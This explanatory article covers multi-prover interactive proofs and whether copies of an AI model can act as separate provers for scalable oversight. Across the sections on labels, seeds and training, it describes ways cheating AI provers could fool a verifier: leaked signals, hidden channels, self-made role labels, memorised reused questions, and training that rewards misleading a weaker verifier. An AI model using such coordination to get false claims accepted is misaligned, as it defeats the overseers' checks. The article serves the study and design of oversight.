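# Copies of one AI model as provers in a multi-prover proof

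## What a multi-prover proof assumes about its provers

A multi-prover interactive proof (MIP) is a way to check a claim that is too hard to check directly. A weak but trusted party, the verifier, questions two or more powerful but untrusted parties, the provers, and accepts or rejects the claim based on their answers. The provers may plan together beforehand, but they cannot communicate once the questioning starts. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues (1988) introduced the model in *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* as a new basis for cryptography. It later became central to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve.

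AI safety researchers have since become interested in proofs of this kind, because the people who train an AI model may no longer be able to check its output themselves. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI model as the untrusted prover and a weaker model or a human as the verifier. A proof with two provers then needs a second model, and the easiest one to get is a copy of the first, meaning a separate run with the same weights (the numbers set by training). Depending on how an engineer sets them up, two copies may also share other things, such as a random seed, a memory or a folder of files. Whether the verifier can still rely on the proof depends on what the definition of a multi-prover proof requires of its provers.

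### Completeness and soundness

In the simplest case, a verifier and one prover both receive the claim and exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects. The verifier must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. It may toss coins that the prover never sees. The prover has unlimited computing power.

Completeness is the guarantee that honest provers can get the verifier to accept a true claim. Soundness is measured by the soundness error, the highest probability with which any permitted cheating strategy gets the verifier to accept a false claim. Ben-Or and colleagues require the verifier to accept true claims with probability at least 2/3 and false ones with probability at most 1/3. Guan and colleagues use a stricter form, in which honest provers always succeed and the soundness error is whatever number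 the proof's designer can establish. The exact thresholds matter little, since a verifier can repeat the questioning with fresh random choices until the error is small enough.

The bound in that definition covers every strategy the rules permit, including those that only a prover with unlimited computing power could find. It therefore does not weaken as AI models become more capable, which is much of its appeal. But it does not apply to provers that break the rules, and with several provers the main rule is the one about communication.

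### What the provers may and may not share

In the 1988 model, the two provers can talk freely before the verifier appears and agree on the best joint strategy they can find. Once the questioning starts, neither can send the other a message or see the other's exchange with the verifier. Ben-Or and colleagues compare them to two suspects who rehearse an alibi together and then face interrogation in separate rooms. More formally, Guan and colleagues require each prover's messages to depend only on the claim, the agreed strategy and that prover's own exchange with the verifier.

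This condition restricts only how information moves. The provers can be identical machines that reason in the same way and share the same interests. Soundness holds even if they cooperate fully to deceive the verifier using a pre-agreed strategy, which is a rule, settered before any question is asked, that gives each prover's answer to each question it might receive.

The provers may also have shared randomness, a random string that all of them know and that is independent of the verifier's questions. In the formal definition of 1988 every prover can read the same endless tape of random bits. Honest provers can have good use for it, as the paper's own first protocol shows. There, one prover commits to a hidden bit m and the other reveals it later:

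1. The provers read a random number r from their tape, which is 0, 1 or 2.
2. The verifier tosses a coin c and sends the result to the first prover only.
3. The first prover replies with m + r if c is 0 and with m − r if c is 1, counting modulo 3 (so that 3 wraps round to 0).
4. Later the second prover announces r, and the verifier works back to m.

Suppose the provers want to change the bit after step 3. The second prover must then announce a false r, either one too high or one too low. Which of the two works depends on c, which the second prover has never seen. If it guesses wrong, the verifier's sum is 2, which is not a bit, and the attempt fails. The provers therefore succeed half of the time, and ten separate commitments to the same bit would cut their chance to 1 in 1,024. The shared r hides the bit from the verifier but doesn't help the provers cheat, because the second prover still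 doesn't know c, which is part of the first prover's conversation with the verifier.

### Why separation helps

A lone prover hears every question, so it can choose each answer to fit all the earlier ones. If a verifier has time to ask only two of a million possible questions, the prover can make up a second answer that agrees with its first, without having consistent answers to all million.

The entries in a written table of answers are fixed before the verifier asks anything. *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, by Babai, Fortnow and Lund, describes how two separated provers can stand in for such a table. The verifier puts all its questions to the first prover, then picks one of them at random and puts it to the second. The second prover sees only that question, so its possible answers amount to a fixed table, and the verifier may catch the first prover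 if any of its answers differ from that table. If the verifier asks ten questions and the first prover departs from the table on just one, the verifier notices with probability 1/10. Provers that can cheat only by departing from the table once in every repetition would get through a hundred repetitions undetected with a probability of about 0.00003.

Babai and colleagues note that the provers in this construction may talk to each other between repetitions. The chance of successful cheating in any one repetition has the same upper bound whatever happened before it, so the provers need to be kept apart only during each repetition.

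Separating the provers greatly expands what a verifier can check. The class of problems with single-prover proofs is called IP, and it equals PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long the computation takes. The class of problems with multi-prover proofs is called MIP, and it equals NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have a written proof that a computer can check in exponential time. That proof may be exponentially long, so a polynomial-time verifier could not read all of it, but it can check the proof by questioning two provers.

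In 1988 nobody knew whether two provers could establish anything that one could not; Ben-Or and colleagues listed it as an open problem, although they did show that a third prover adds nothing to what two can do. Babai and colleagues proved MIP = NEXP, and they put the whole jump from PSPACE to NEXP down to the difference between a prover that adapts its answers and a table that cannot. (Theorists believe that NEXP is strictly larger than PSPACE, but nobody has proved it.)

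Guan and colleagues point out that neither theorem relativizes, which means that neither carries over to computations that consult a black box, such as a human judgement or an outside database. This limits how directly the theorems apply to AI models, because many tasks that people would like to check include such a step. Later work tries to get around this by restricting the computations in question. Keeping provers apart is valuable regardless of this limitation, as a game with three questions and two possible answers shows.

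### The triangle game

Two provers claim that they can colour the corners of a triangle red and blue so that neighbouring corners always differ. The claim is false, since among three corners two must have the same colour, and in a triangle any two corners are neighbours. The verifier numbers the corners 0, 1 and 2 and tests the claim like this:

1. It picks a corner i at random and sends i to the first prover.
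2. It tosses a fair coin and sends the second prover either i again or the next corner round the triangle (after 2 comes 0).
3. Each prover replies with a colour.
4. If both provers received the same corner, the verifier accepts when the colours match. If they received neighbours, it accepts when the colours differ.

This is the smallest case of the odd-cycle game, which Cleve, Høyer and colleagues analyse for cycles of any odd length n in *Consequences and Limits of Nonlocal Strategies* (2010; first version presented in 2004). In *Experimental Quantum Advantage in the Odd-Cycle Game* (2024), Drmota, Main and colleagues illustrate the game with a round table that has an odd number of seats. If someone lays red and blue plates in turn around the table, two plates of the same colour end up side by side.

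Six question pairs are possible, each with probability 1/6. The provers could agree on one colouring in advance, say red for corner 0, blue for corner 1 and red for corner 2, and answer from it.

| First prover receives | Second prover receives | Verifier requires | Answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same colour | red, red | win |
| 0 | 1 | different colours | red, blue | win |
| 1 | 1 | same colour | blue, blue | win |
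| 1 | 2 | different colours | blue, red | win |
| 2 | 2 | same colour | red, red | win |
| 2 | 0 | different colours | red, red | lose |

The plan wins five times in six, and no pre-agreed strategy does better, even if the two provers use different colourings. Suppose a strategy wins on all six pairs, and let aᵢ and bᵢ be the first and second provers' colours for corner i. Then a₀ = b₀ ≠ a₂ = b₂ ≠ a₁ = b₁ ≠ a₀. This chain starts and ends at a₀ but changes colour three times. With only two colours, three changes lead from one colour to the other, so the first prover would have to give corner 0 both colours.

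The same count shows that every pre-agreed strategy loses on an odd number of pairs. There are 64 such strategies, because each of the two provers chooses one of two colours for each of three corners. Twelve of them lose on one pair, 40 on three and 12 on five.

The soundness error of a single round is therefore 5/6, which is poor, but repetition reduces it. If the verifier plays one round after another with fresh random choices and rejects at the first loss, the provers' chance of winning every round falls below 1 per cent after 26 rounds. Repetition does not hurt honest provers with a true claim. If the figure had been a square, for example, they could have coloured its corners alternately and won every round.

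This arithmetic holds only if the verifier runs the rounds one at a time. If it sends each prover all its questions at once, the prover can let each answer depend on the other questions it received. Kempe and Regev (2009), in *No Strong Parallel Repetition with Entangled and Non-signaling Provers*, recount a result by Ran Raz on this game. For a cycle of n corners, the provers' best chance of winning one round is 1 − 1/(2n), so their best chance of winning n² separate rounds is roughly e^(−n/2), which approaches zero as n grows. If the verifier asks the questions for all n² rounds at once, their best chance of winning them all stays above a positive constant however large n is.

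### How the odds rise with what the provers share

So far, the provers have shared only a plan. If they share more, they can coordinate their answers more closely, and if they share enough, the game no longer tests anything.

| What the provers have | Best chance of winning one round |
|---|---|
| A pre-agreed strategy | 5/6, about 0.833 |
| A pre-agreed strategy and shared randomness | 5/6, about 0.833 |
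| Quantum entanglement | cos²(π/12), about 0.933 |
| Any no-signalling correlation | 1 |
| Open communication | 1 |

Shared randomness does not improve the provers' best chance of convincing the verifier, because a random mixture of fixed plans cannot beat the best plan in the mixture. Theorists take this for granted and often do not treat shared randomness as a separate class of strategies. In *Oracularization and Two-Prover One-Round Interactive Proofs against Nonlocal Strategies* (2008), for instance, the smallest class of strategies already lets the provers share any classical random source.

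The first gain comes from entanglement, a link between quantum particles that makes measurements on them agree more often than any plan or shared random string could. Each prover keeps one particle of an entangled pair, measures it in a way that depends on the question, and reads its colour off the result, without sending the other prover anything. Cleve and colleagues give the best possible winning probability for a cycle of n corners as cos²(π/4n), which gives the 0.933 for a triangle.

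Laboratories have only recently been able to approach that figure. Drmota and colleagues trapped two strontium ions about two metres apart and entangled them using light that each ion emitted into an optical fibre. Such entanglement does not arise by accident. It had to be prepared afresh before every round, which took around 30 milliseconds on average. Over 101,000 rounds, on cycles of 3 to 27 corners, the pair averaged 97.8 per cent of the quantum limit, and on the triangle it exceeded the 5/6 ceiling by about 26 standard errors.

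A no-signalling correlation is a joint pattern of answers in which no prover's answers reveal anything about the question another received. Formally, the probabilities of the first prover's answers, taken alone, are the same whatever the second prover's question was, and the other way round. For the triangle game there is a pattern of this sort that always wins:

- When both provers receive the same corner, they answer red and red half of the time and blue and blue the other half.
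- When they receive neighbours, they answer red and blue half of the time and blue and red the other half.

Each prover's answer, taken alone, is a fair coin toss, whatever question the other prover received. Kempe and Regev note that the no-signalling value of the odd-cycle game is therefore exactly 1.

Open communication also lets the provers win with probability 1, using a much simpler strategy. The first prover answers red and tells the second its question, and the second answers red or blue as the rule requires. The verifier is then no better off than with a single prover. The provers can do this with only one well-chosen leaked bit.

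Toner's *Monogamy of nonlocal quantum correlations* gives the general ordering: in any such game, the best chance of winning with entanglement is at least the classical one, and the best chance with no-signalling correlations is at least as high as with entanglement. In the triangle game, no-signalling provers can win with probability 1, so the game doesn't separate them from provers who can talk. A variant by Kempe and Regev does. The provers must give matching answers along a line of n points, except that one end must always get the answer 1 and the other end the answer 2. Provers who can talk win every time, because they know when both of them are at an end. No-signalling provers lose with a probability of order 1/n, because each prover's answers have to drift from 1 to 2 somewhere along the line, and any drift causes some mismatches.

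The correlations available to the provers affect what a verifier can check. *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (Gutoski, 2010) reviews results on proofs in which the verifier sends one question to each of two provers and receives one answer from each. With ordinary separated provers, such proofs can verify every problem in NEXP. If cheating provers can use any no-signalling correlation, such proofs can verify only problems in PSPACE, the same class that a single prover can prove over many rounds.

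### "No-signalling" and signalling channels

"No-signalling" means that the provers' answers must not carry information about each other's questions. Anything that lets one prover's answer depend on a question put to another prover is a signalling channel and breaks this limit, even if it does not look like a message. For example, Babai and colleagues note that a prover might learn something from when a question arrives. Their definition excludes this by making each answer a function of the text the prover has received. A verifier can also exclude it in practice by fixing the order and time of every message in advance.

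Gutoski explains that provers cannot in general produce a no-signalling correlation without communicating, even though nobody could use the finished correlation to communicate, so "no-signalling" does not mean "no channel needed". The winning pattern for the triangle is an example. Two provers with a shared coin and a hidden line between them could produce it easily: the first answers with the colour the coin gives, and the second, having learned the first one's question, answers with the same colour or the opposite one. Each prover's answers, taken alone, would look random. A verifier therefore has to know how the provers are connected, because it cannot rule out a channel by checking that each prover's answers are statistically unaffected by the other's questions.

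Toner analysed a version of the odd-cycle game with a third prover, who gets the same question as the second and must give the same answer. The provers' best chance of winning then drops back to 1 − 1/(2n), or 5/6 for the triangle, even if they share entanglement or any other no-signalling correlation. If the provers can talk, adding the third doesn't help the verifier, because all three can agree on what to say.

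Most of these distinctions don't matter for copies of an AI model. The copies run on ordinary computers and have no entangled particles to measure, so they cannot use entanglement to reach 0.933. Without a channel, each copy's output depends only on its own input and any random numbers it has, so two copies can reach at most 5/6, whether or not they share randomness. With a channel, they can reach 1. This is an inference from the definitions above, not a published theorem about AI models. It assumes only that the engineer who runs the copies has found everything that connects them.

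## Copies that share only their weights

The simplest way to get two provers from one AI model is to run two copies of it. The verifier communicates with each copy separately, and neither copy sees the other's questions or answers. Each copy also draws its own random numbers. The copies then share only their weights, which were fixed before the verifier chose its first question.

### The argument step by step

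A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. The software that runs it picks one piece at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. If the randomness in these picks is fixed, the same input always produces the same answer, so the model is a function f from inputs to answers.

1. The first copy receives the claim x and a question q. Its answer is f(x, q).
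2. The second copy receives x and a question r. Its answer is f(x, r).
3. The first answer does not depend on r, and the second does not depend on q. The copies are therefore following a pre-agreed strategy, one in which both provers use the same rule.
4. The soundness error is an upper limit on how often any pair of rules can get a false claim accepted, and f paired with itself is one such pair.
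5. Two copies therefore get a false claim accepted no more often than the soundness error allows.

The fourth step rests on the definition of soundness. Guan and colleagues require the bound to hold for every combination of cheating provers. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) requires it to hold for all pairs. Neither definition requires the provers to be different. Applying these definitions to AI models is a small inference.

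In a longer exchange, each copy's input also includes the verifier's earlier messages to that copy. Guan and colleagues call the rule a next-message function, because it takes the claim and the messages so far and gives the next reply. Random choices don't change the conclusion either, for the same reason that shared randomness doesn't help cheating provers.

The argument holds whatever happens inside the model. A copy may reason for an hour before it answers, or work out that it is probably one of two copies and try to guess what the other will reply. All of this is part of how it computes f, and the soundness error is a bound that holds for every f.

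### One function in every role

The steps above give both copies the same rule, whereas provers in general may follow different ones. Guan and colleagues prove a result that closes this gap (Lemma A.6 in their paper). They take any multi-prover proof and replace all its provers with a single one that the verifier can return to a saved state. The construction works like this:

1. The new verifier does what the old one did, except that it attaches the number i to every message meant for prover i.
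2. To get prover i's reply, it shows the single prover only the messages numbered i.
3. An honest single prover reads the number and answers as prover i would have answered, so true claims still pass.
4. A cheating single prover follows some function F. Let "cheating prover i" be the rule that takes the messages m₁, …, mⱼ and answers F((i, m₁), …, (i, mⱼ)).
5. Each of these rules uses only its own prover's messages, so together they form a permitted strategy in the original proof. The verifier receives exactly the same answers from them as from F, and F therefore succeeds no more often than the original soundness error allows.

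The soundness error does not rise, the verifier's only extra work is attaching the numbers, and the honest prover's running time stays the same. The result holds for any number of provers, even when all parties can query the same black box.

The lemma is about one prover that returns to a saved state, but its proof uses only the fact that a single function answers each list of messages separately, which is also true of separate copies of a model. The number i is then a role label, text in a copy's input that tells it which prover to act as, such as a first line that reads "You are prover 2".

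Labelled copies can use every strategy that two separate provers could agree on in advance, and no others. The engineer writes the labels before the verifier picks any questions, so a copy cannot use its label to learn what the other copy will be asked. In the triangle game, a labelled copy can receive six different inputs, because either of two labels can come with any of three corners. There are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign red or blue to these inputs, and they are exactly the 64 strategies available to two separate provers.

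### What copies lose without labels

If the engineer leaves out the labels, the copies have fewer strategies. In the triangle game, an unlabelled copy sees only a corner number, so f is one of eight colourings, and both copies must use the same one. The six colourings that use both colours win with probability 5/6. The other two give every corner the same colour, so they win only when both copies receive the same corner, which happens half of the time.

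In six of the twelve best pre-agreed strategies for this game, both provers use the same colouring. Unlabelled copies can therefore still reach the best result available to any separated provers.

Copies that share only their weights are at a large disadvantage in a game where they must give different answers. In one such game, the verifier sends both provers the same question and accepts only if one answers red and the other blue. Two people who planned together could win every time by agreeing in advance who says red. Two unlabelled copies with no randomness always give the same answer, so they never win. If each copy draws its own random numbers and answers red with probability p, they win with probability 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 when p is 1/2.

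| What the two copies have | Best chance in the triangle game | Best chance in the "answer differently" game |
|---|---|---|
| No labels and no randomness | 5/6 | 0 |
| No labels, separate random numbers | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Role labels | 5/6 | 1 |
| For comparison: two provers free to plan | 5/6 | 1 |

Shared weights can therefore help cheating provers less than free planning would. A verifier would be unwise to rely on this, though, because copies can easily end up with unintended labels that tell them apart. The start time of a run or the name of the machine could serve as a label if it appears in the input. A copy can often tell its role from the questions too. In the protocol by Babai and colleagues described earlier, one prover receives a list of questions and the other receives a single question, so each copy could tell from the length of its input which prover it is.

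Copies can also create their own labels. Suppose the "answer differently" game runs for ten rounds and each copy can see its own earlier answers. Each copy answers at random in the first round and repeats that answer afterwards, so if the first answers differ, all the later ones will too. This strategy wins all ten rounds with probability 1/2, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for copies that start afresh every round. It can't raise the chance of successful cheating above the soundness error, which already allows for labelled provers, but it does make leaving labels out a poor way to push the risk below that limit.

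Honest provers, however, may need the labels. If a proof requires its two honest provers to answer the same question differently, unlabelled copies will often fail to establish a true claim, and the proof loses its completeness. Not every proof with different parts has this problem. In the commitment protocol from 1988, one prover receives the verifier's coin and the other receives a request to reveal r, so a single set of instructions can cover both cases. If a prover can't determine its part from its question, the engineer can add a label, which by Lemma A.6 does not change the soundness error.

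### Training as the time for planning

Two copies of a model never meet to agree on a story, as human conspirators must, but their shared training process serves as the planning period in a multi-prover proof. Both copies can use everything that training has put into the weights by the time questioning starts.

Training may also optimise the copies' shared plan, rather than just supply one by accident. If engineers train a model as both provers and reward it whenever the verifier accepts, training selects for pairs of answers that the verifier accepts, even when the claim is false. Suppose two copies start out answering red for every corner of the triangle, which wins half of the time. A change to the weights that makes both copies answer blue for one corner raises their chance of winning to 5/6, so training would tend to favour it. No later change can raise the chance above 5/6.

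The limit holds only if the verifier picks its questions at random after training has ended. Suppose it used the same list of corner pairs, in the same order, during and after training. The weights could then store a correct answer for each round, and the copies would win every time without communicating. Their strategy would no longer be independent of the questions, so the soundness bound would not apply. Reusing test questions or using a published random seed creates the same problem.

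*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) gives a formal model of joint training of this kind, in which the provers and the verifier are all neural networks that learn from rewards. In its two-prover protocol, both provers have the same loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce. This loss falls when the verifier accepts more claims, whether true or false. The verifier's loss is the sum of its two kinds of mistake, rejecting true claims and accepting false ones.

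In their account, the outcomes of this game that amount to a working proof system are equilibria in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the provers then choose a joint response, with each side at or close to its best result. Since the provers can agree on a joint strategy and a shared random signal beforehand, the proof of the theorem treats their combined strategy as a single player's, though each prover still exchanges messages with the verifier separately.

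The theorem gives a limited guarantee. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if its worst-case chance of rejecting a true claim and its worst-case chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 1, so a valid system could still be wrong quite often. They show that the right equilibria are exactly the valid systems, but not that training will reach one. Their losses also measure the worst case over all inputs, while ordinary training reduces the average error over a set of examples. They give conditions under which a low average error also limits the worst-case error, but acknowledge that these conditions do not always hold.

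When the verifier is also a trained network, the soundness error may be unknown. Joint training can then produce provers that fool the verifier more and more often, and no theorem limits how often. Hammond and Adam-Day state that the strong guarantees from complexity theory do not carry over to their trained systems. They also warn that such training teaches a powerful prover, at least in part, to mislead a weaker verifier.

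### An early experiment with two provers

Hammond and Adam-Day also tested their protocols. In their framework, messages travel through channels, and each participant sees only the channels it belongs to. The two-prover protocol gives the verifier a separate channel to each prover, so neither prover sees what the other receives or writes. They compared it with four alternatives:

- a single prover that the verifier can question over several rounds;
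- a single prover that sends one message and takes no questions;
- a debate between two provers, one arguing for acceptance and the other for rejection;
- a protocol in which the verifier receives a message from either a helpful or an unhelpful prover, without knowing which.

Their first task was to decide whether two small graphs (sets of points joined by lines) are the same apart from the order of their points. They trained small, purpose-built neural networks on 10,000 pairs of graphs with about ten points each, giving the provers more processing layers than the verifier. Over several rounds with a single prover, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. Adding a second prover did not improve the verifier's accuracy.

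Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this result to the task. A verifier can do well by picking a point in one graph and asking a prover for the matching point in the other, and they think this strategy is harder to learn with two provers. The result therefore gives little evidence about the value of separating provers in general, but it does show that a protocol that is stronger in theory can be weaker in practice if the verifier has to learn how to use it.

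In the second task, which was closer to a realistic use, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met a written specification. Hammond and Adam-Day used 4,877 programming problems, each with one correct solution and one into which a language model had inserted a subtle bug. The median edit was seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifier was the weaker GPT-4o-mini, both OpenAI models from 2024. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day retrained each model on the conversations in which it had earned a reward.

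The two provers therefore started from the same weights. It is unclear from the description of the training whether both then used one retrained model or each had its own. This makes no difference to soundness, because a soundness bound, if the protocol had one, would cover both cases. It would matter for measuring how copies differ from other pairs of provers, which the experiment did not do.

All the protocols did somewhat better than a verifier trained to work alone. The two protocols with cooperative questioning, one with a single prover and one with two, gained the most, at around 11 per cent each. The second prover helped on a different measure. When Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times on each test program, the two-prover protocol had the smallest share of programs that the verifier got wrong all ten times.

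This lead depended on the training method. In a second version, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the correct one in some of the training conversations, starting with 80 per cent and ending with none. Every protocol then had fewer programs on which the verifier always failed, and debate did especially well. The verifier working alone also became much more accurate. So the experiment provides only weak evidence that a second prover helps.

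The published conversations also suggest that the verifier made little use of the provers' separation. In the triangle game and in the protocol by Babai and colleagues, the verifier benefits from asking both provers about the same thing and comparing their answers. In the two sample conversations from the two-prover protocol, one from before training and one from after, the verifier never asks both provers the same question. For example, it asks one how a loop builds up a fraction and the other whether the order of operations could cause errors. Two samples prove little, but in these the verifier consults the provers more than it checks their answers against each other.

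A learned verifier can also pass information between provers. In a sample conversation from the debate protocol, the trained verifier begins a question to one prover by mentioning an explanation the other has just given. Multi-prover proofs allow the verifier to base its question to one prover on the other's answers, but anyone calculating the soundness error must account for this, and nobody has done so for a trained verifier.

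### What has followed

*Neural Interactive Proofs* appeared in December 2024, and Hammond and Adam-Day presented it at a major machine learning conference in 2025. Later research has used parts of the idea, mostly with a single prover.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) names the work as its closest predecessor but uses ready-made language models without training either side. It examines whether the verifier's verdict can separate reliable answers from those a system should withhold, and does not claim soundness or completeness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance for every strategy a prover could use from those that limit only the average error over some collection of tasks. This distinction also applies to the experiments above. Hammond and Adam-Day measured how a verifier performed against the particular provers their training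 produced, which is closer to measuring average error.

Researchers who want a guarantee against every strategy have mostly tried to do without a second prover. In *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), Chen, Kalai and Xi construct single-prover proofs in which an honest prover needs only polynomial time. The verifier is faster still and consults the black box far less often than the full computation would. Their protocols do not assume that any AI model is honest, but they apply only to restricted kinds of computation.

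In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models play the honest prover on 100 tasks. In each task, a model had to follow a fixed protocol to convince a computer program of a true claim. The program would accept a false claim with a probability of at most 2⁻²³, or about 1 in 8 million. All the claims were true, so the test measured completeness in practice, not soundness.

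OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 of the 100 tasks on average, and the related model GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. On the 40 tasks that required several rounds of questions, Sol averaged 21 passes and Terra 9. Many failures had little to do with the mathematics. Shu and colleagues found that mistakes in following the protocol or using tools affected 17.5 per cent of Sol's attempts at those 40 tasks and 45 per cent of Terra's. Sol failed eight tasks despite finding the right method, and Terra failed seven this way. A pair of copies could have more trouble with the rules than a single prover, because they must also keep to their assigned roles, but Shu and colleagues did not test pairs.

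The two-prover approach has advanced mainly in conventional software. Czerner and colleagues built a protocol that checks whether a logical formula is impossible to satisfy. A full proof of this can be exponentially longer than the formula, but their verifier runs in time proportional to the formula's length because it questions two provers about the proof instead of reading it. In tests on formulas with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than a standard checker, while the provers took roughly 150 times as long as the program that had found the proof. The provers are ordinary programs, but the protocol has a proven bound on its soundness error, which the experiments with trained verifiers lack. By the argument above, that bound would also cover two separated copies of a language model.

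### Whether one agent can be two provers

Some readers will object that two copies of a model are one agent and should count as one prover. The copies have the same knowledge and aims, and each can predict the other's answer to any question by considering what its own would be.

The triangle game shows why this is not enough. Suppose both copies use the colouring red, blue, red for corners 0, 1 and 2, and the second copy receives corner 0. From the rules, it can infer that the first copy received either corner 0 or corner 2, and it can predict that the first copy will answer red in both cases. The second copy must answer red if the first received corner 0, and blue if the first received corner 2. Knowing exactly how the first copy will answer does not help the second copy choose, because it does not know which corner the first copy received.

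A single prover asked q and then r can base its second answer on both questions, while a separate copy asked only r can base its answer only on r. This is the only difference between one prover and two, so it doesn't matter whether the provers are the same model. One model run twice on separate inputs counts as two provers. If two unrelated models can read each other's conversations, they count as one prover, because every answer can then depend on every question.

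The objection is also weak here because the soundness error already covers provers that cooperate fully. Copies of an AI model may cooperate more smoothly than two strangers would, but they cannot do better than full cooperation. The objection is stronger against methods that rely on participants making different mistakes, such as a majority vote.

Czerner and colleagues point out that a verifier cannot check whether two provers are independent, so using a multi-prover proof always requires some trust. They conclude that such proofs can provide safety but not security, which in the usual sense of those words means protection against faults but not against deliberate attack. This problem applies to any two provers, whether or not they are copies, and is serious if the provers are AI models that may be trying to deceive.

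In practice, copies of an AI model are often easier to keep separate than the provers Czerner and colleagues have in mind, which run on an untrusted machine. Guan and colleagues point out that the party checking an AI model often controls the computer it runs on. That party can start each copy in its own sealed environment and decide what text reaches it. A customer who sends questions to a model over the internet cannot do this and has to trust the provider that the two copies are separate.

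## Copies that share a sampling seed

Engineers who want to reproduce a run exactly often set the sampling seed, the number that fixes the random choices a model makes when it generates text. Two copies started with the same seed share randomness as well as weights, which can help them coordinate if they cheat. In the triangle game, a shared seed can raise a particular pair's chance of winning from 1/2 to 5/6, but no higher unless the seed also gives them information about the verifier's questions.

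### How a seed fixes a model's answers

Sampling software gets its random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns the seed into a sequence of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose a model gives red a probability of 0.6 and blue 0.4, and the software picks red whenever the next number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.6. If that number is 0.55, the copy answers red, and so does any other copy with the same input and seed (though this can fail on servers that handle many requests at once). The copy's answer is then a function f(q, r) of the question q and the seed r.

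In a proof, the two copies often receive different questions, so their probabilities differ. For example, if the second copy's question makes red and blue equally likely, the same 0.55 gives blue. Even so, copies with a shared seed agree far more often than copies with separate ones. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (2024) gives a lower limit on how often they agree under Gumbel sampling. In one version of this method, the software draws a random number for each possible answer, divides it by that answer's probability and picks the answer with the smallest result. If D is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two copies give to any set of answers, copies with a shared seed pick the same answer with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D). When D is 0.1, this is about 0.82, even if there are thousands of possible answers.

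Someone who knew both copies' probabilities could make them agree with probability 1 − D, or 0.9 in this case. *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) proves that no fixed rule for turning shared random numbers into answers achieves this for every pair of distributions, even with only three possible answers. To always reach 1 − D, a copy would need to know something about the other's probabilities, and therefore about the other's question. *Coupling without Communication* also describes a protocol that nearly reaches 1 − D if the copies exchange a few bits, but provers in a multi-prover proof may not communicate with each other.

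A shared seed can be a handicap when the inputs are identical. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* (2025) points out that a second sample drawn from the same distribution with the same random numbers always repeats the first. For example, unlabelled copies with a shared seed cannot win the "answer differently" game.

A seed that is independent of the verifier's questions is shared randomness, which the definition of a multi-prover proof allows. Copies that share a seed have somewhat less randomness than the endless random tape in the 1988 definition provides, because a 32-bit seed can produce only about 4.3 billion different sequences.

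### Why a seed cannot beat the best fixed plan

The proof is an averaging argument. Let π(q₁, q₂) be the probability that the verifier sends question q₁ to the first copy and q₂ to the second, and let τ(r) be the probability of seed r. Let V = 1 if the verifier accepts the answers and V = 0 otherwise.

1. Once r is fixed, the first copy answers q₁ with a_r(q₁) and the second answers q₂ with b_r(q₂). These two rules form a pre-agreed strategy.
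2. That strategy wins with probability w(r) = Σ π(q₁, q₂) · V(a_r(q₁), b_r(q₂) | q₁, q₂), where the sum runs over all question pairs.
3. The copies' overall chance of winning is W = Σ τ(r) · w(r), where the sum runs over all seeds.
4. The weights τ(r) add up to 1, so W is a weighted average of the numbers w(r) and cannot exceed the largest of them.
5. The largest w(r) belongs to a pre-agreed strategy, so it is at most the soundness error.

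Mančinska and Vidick (2014) give nearly this argument in *Unbounded entanglement in nonlocal games*. They include each player's private random numbers in r, so the argument also covers copies with separate seeds, and copies that share a seed but have some random numbers of their own.

If some seed does better than average, cheating provers could have agreed in advance on the strategy it produces and done without the seed. This holds even if the copies don't know which seed is best. *Quantum Proofs* (2016) concludes that shared randomness does not change the power of proofs with classical provers.

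*On the power of multipartite entanglement for pseudotelepathy* (2026) proves that if players can win a game with certainty using shared randomness, they can also do so without it, given the same other resources. A strategy that always wins must win for every value of the random string that can occur, so the players can fix any one of those values in advance. A shared seed therefore cannot let separated copies always win a game that they must sometimes lose without one.

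### A seed in the triangle game

A shared seed lets the copies vary the fixed colouring that wins the triangle game with probability 5/6. Each copy picks a corner at random and answers red for that corner and blue for the other two. The two blue corners are neighbours, so the copies lose if the verifier asks one copy about each. How well this works depends on where the copies get their random numbers.

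| How the copies choose their colours | Chance of winning on the same corner | Chance of winning on neighbours | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent fair coin toss for each answer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Each copy picks its own red corner at random | 5/9 | 4/9 | 1/2 |
| A shared seed picks one red corner for both | 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 |

With separate random numbers, the copies often answer from different colourings, and the plan is no better than tossing coins. With a shared seed, they always use the same colouring and lose only if the verifier asks about its weak edge. This happens with probability 1/6, because the verifier asks about neighbours half the time and the weak edge is one of three. Sharing a seed therefore lets two copies with the same weights and instructions cheat much more successfully. A verifier's designer who had tested only the cases in the first two rows might think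 the game much safer than it is.

A fixed colouring does just as well on average, but a verifier that records the answers could learn to exploit it. If the copies colour the corners red, blue, red in every round, the verifier will soon find that corners 0 and 2 are both red, and can catch the copies by asking about that pair. If the copies instead use the seed to choose the red corner afresh in each round, the verifier can't learn from earlier rounds which pair will share a colour.

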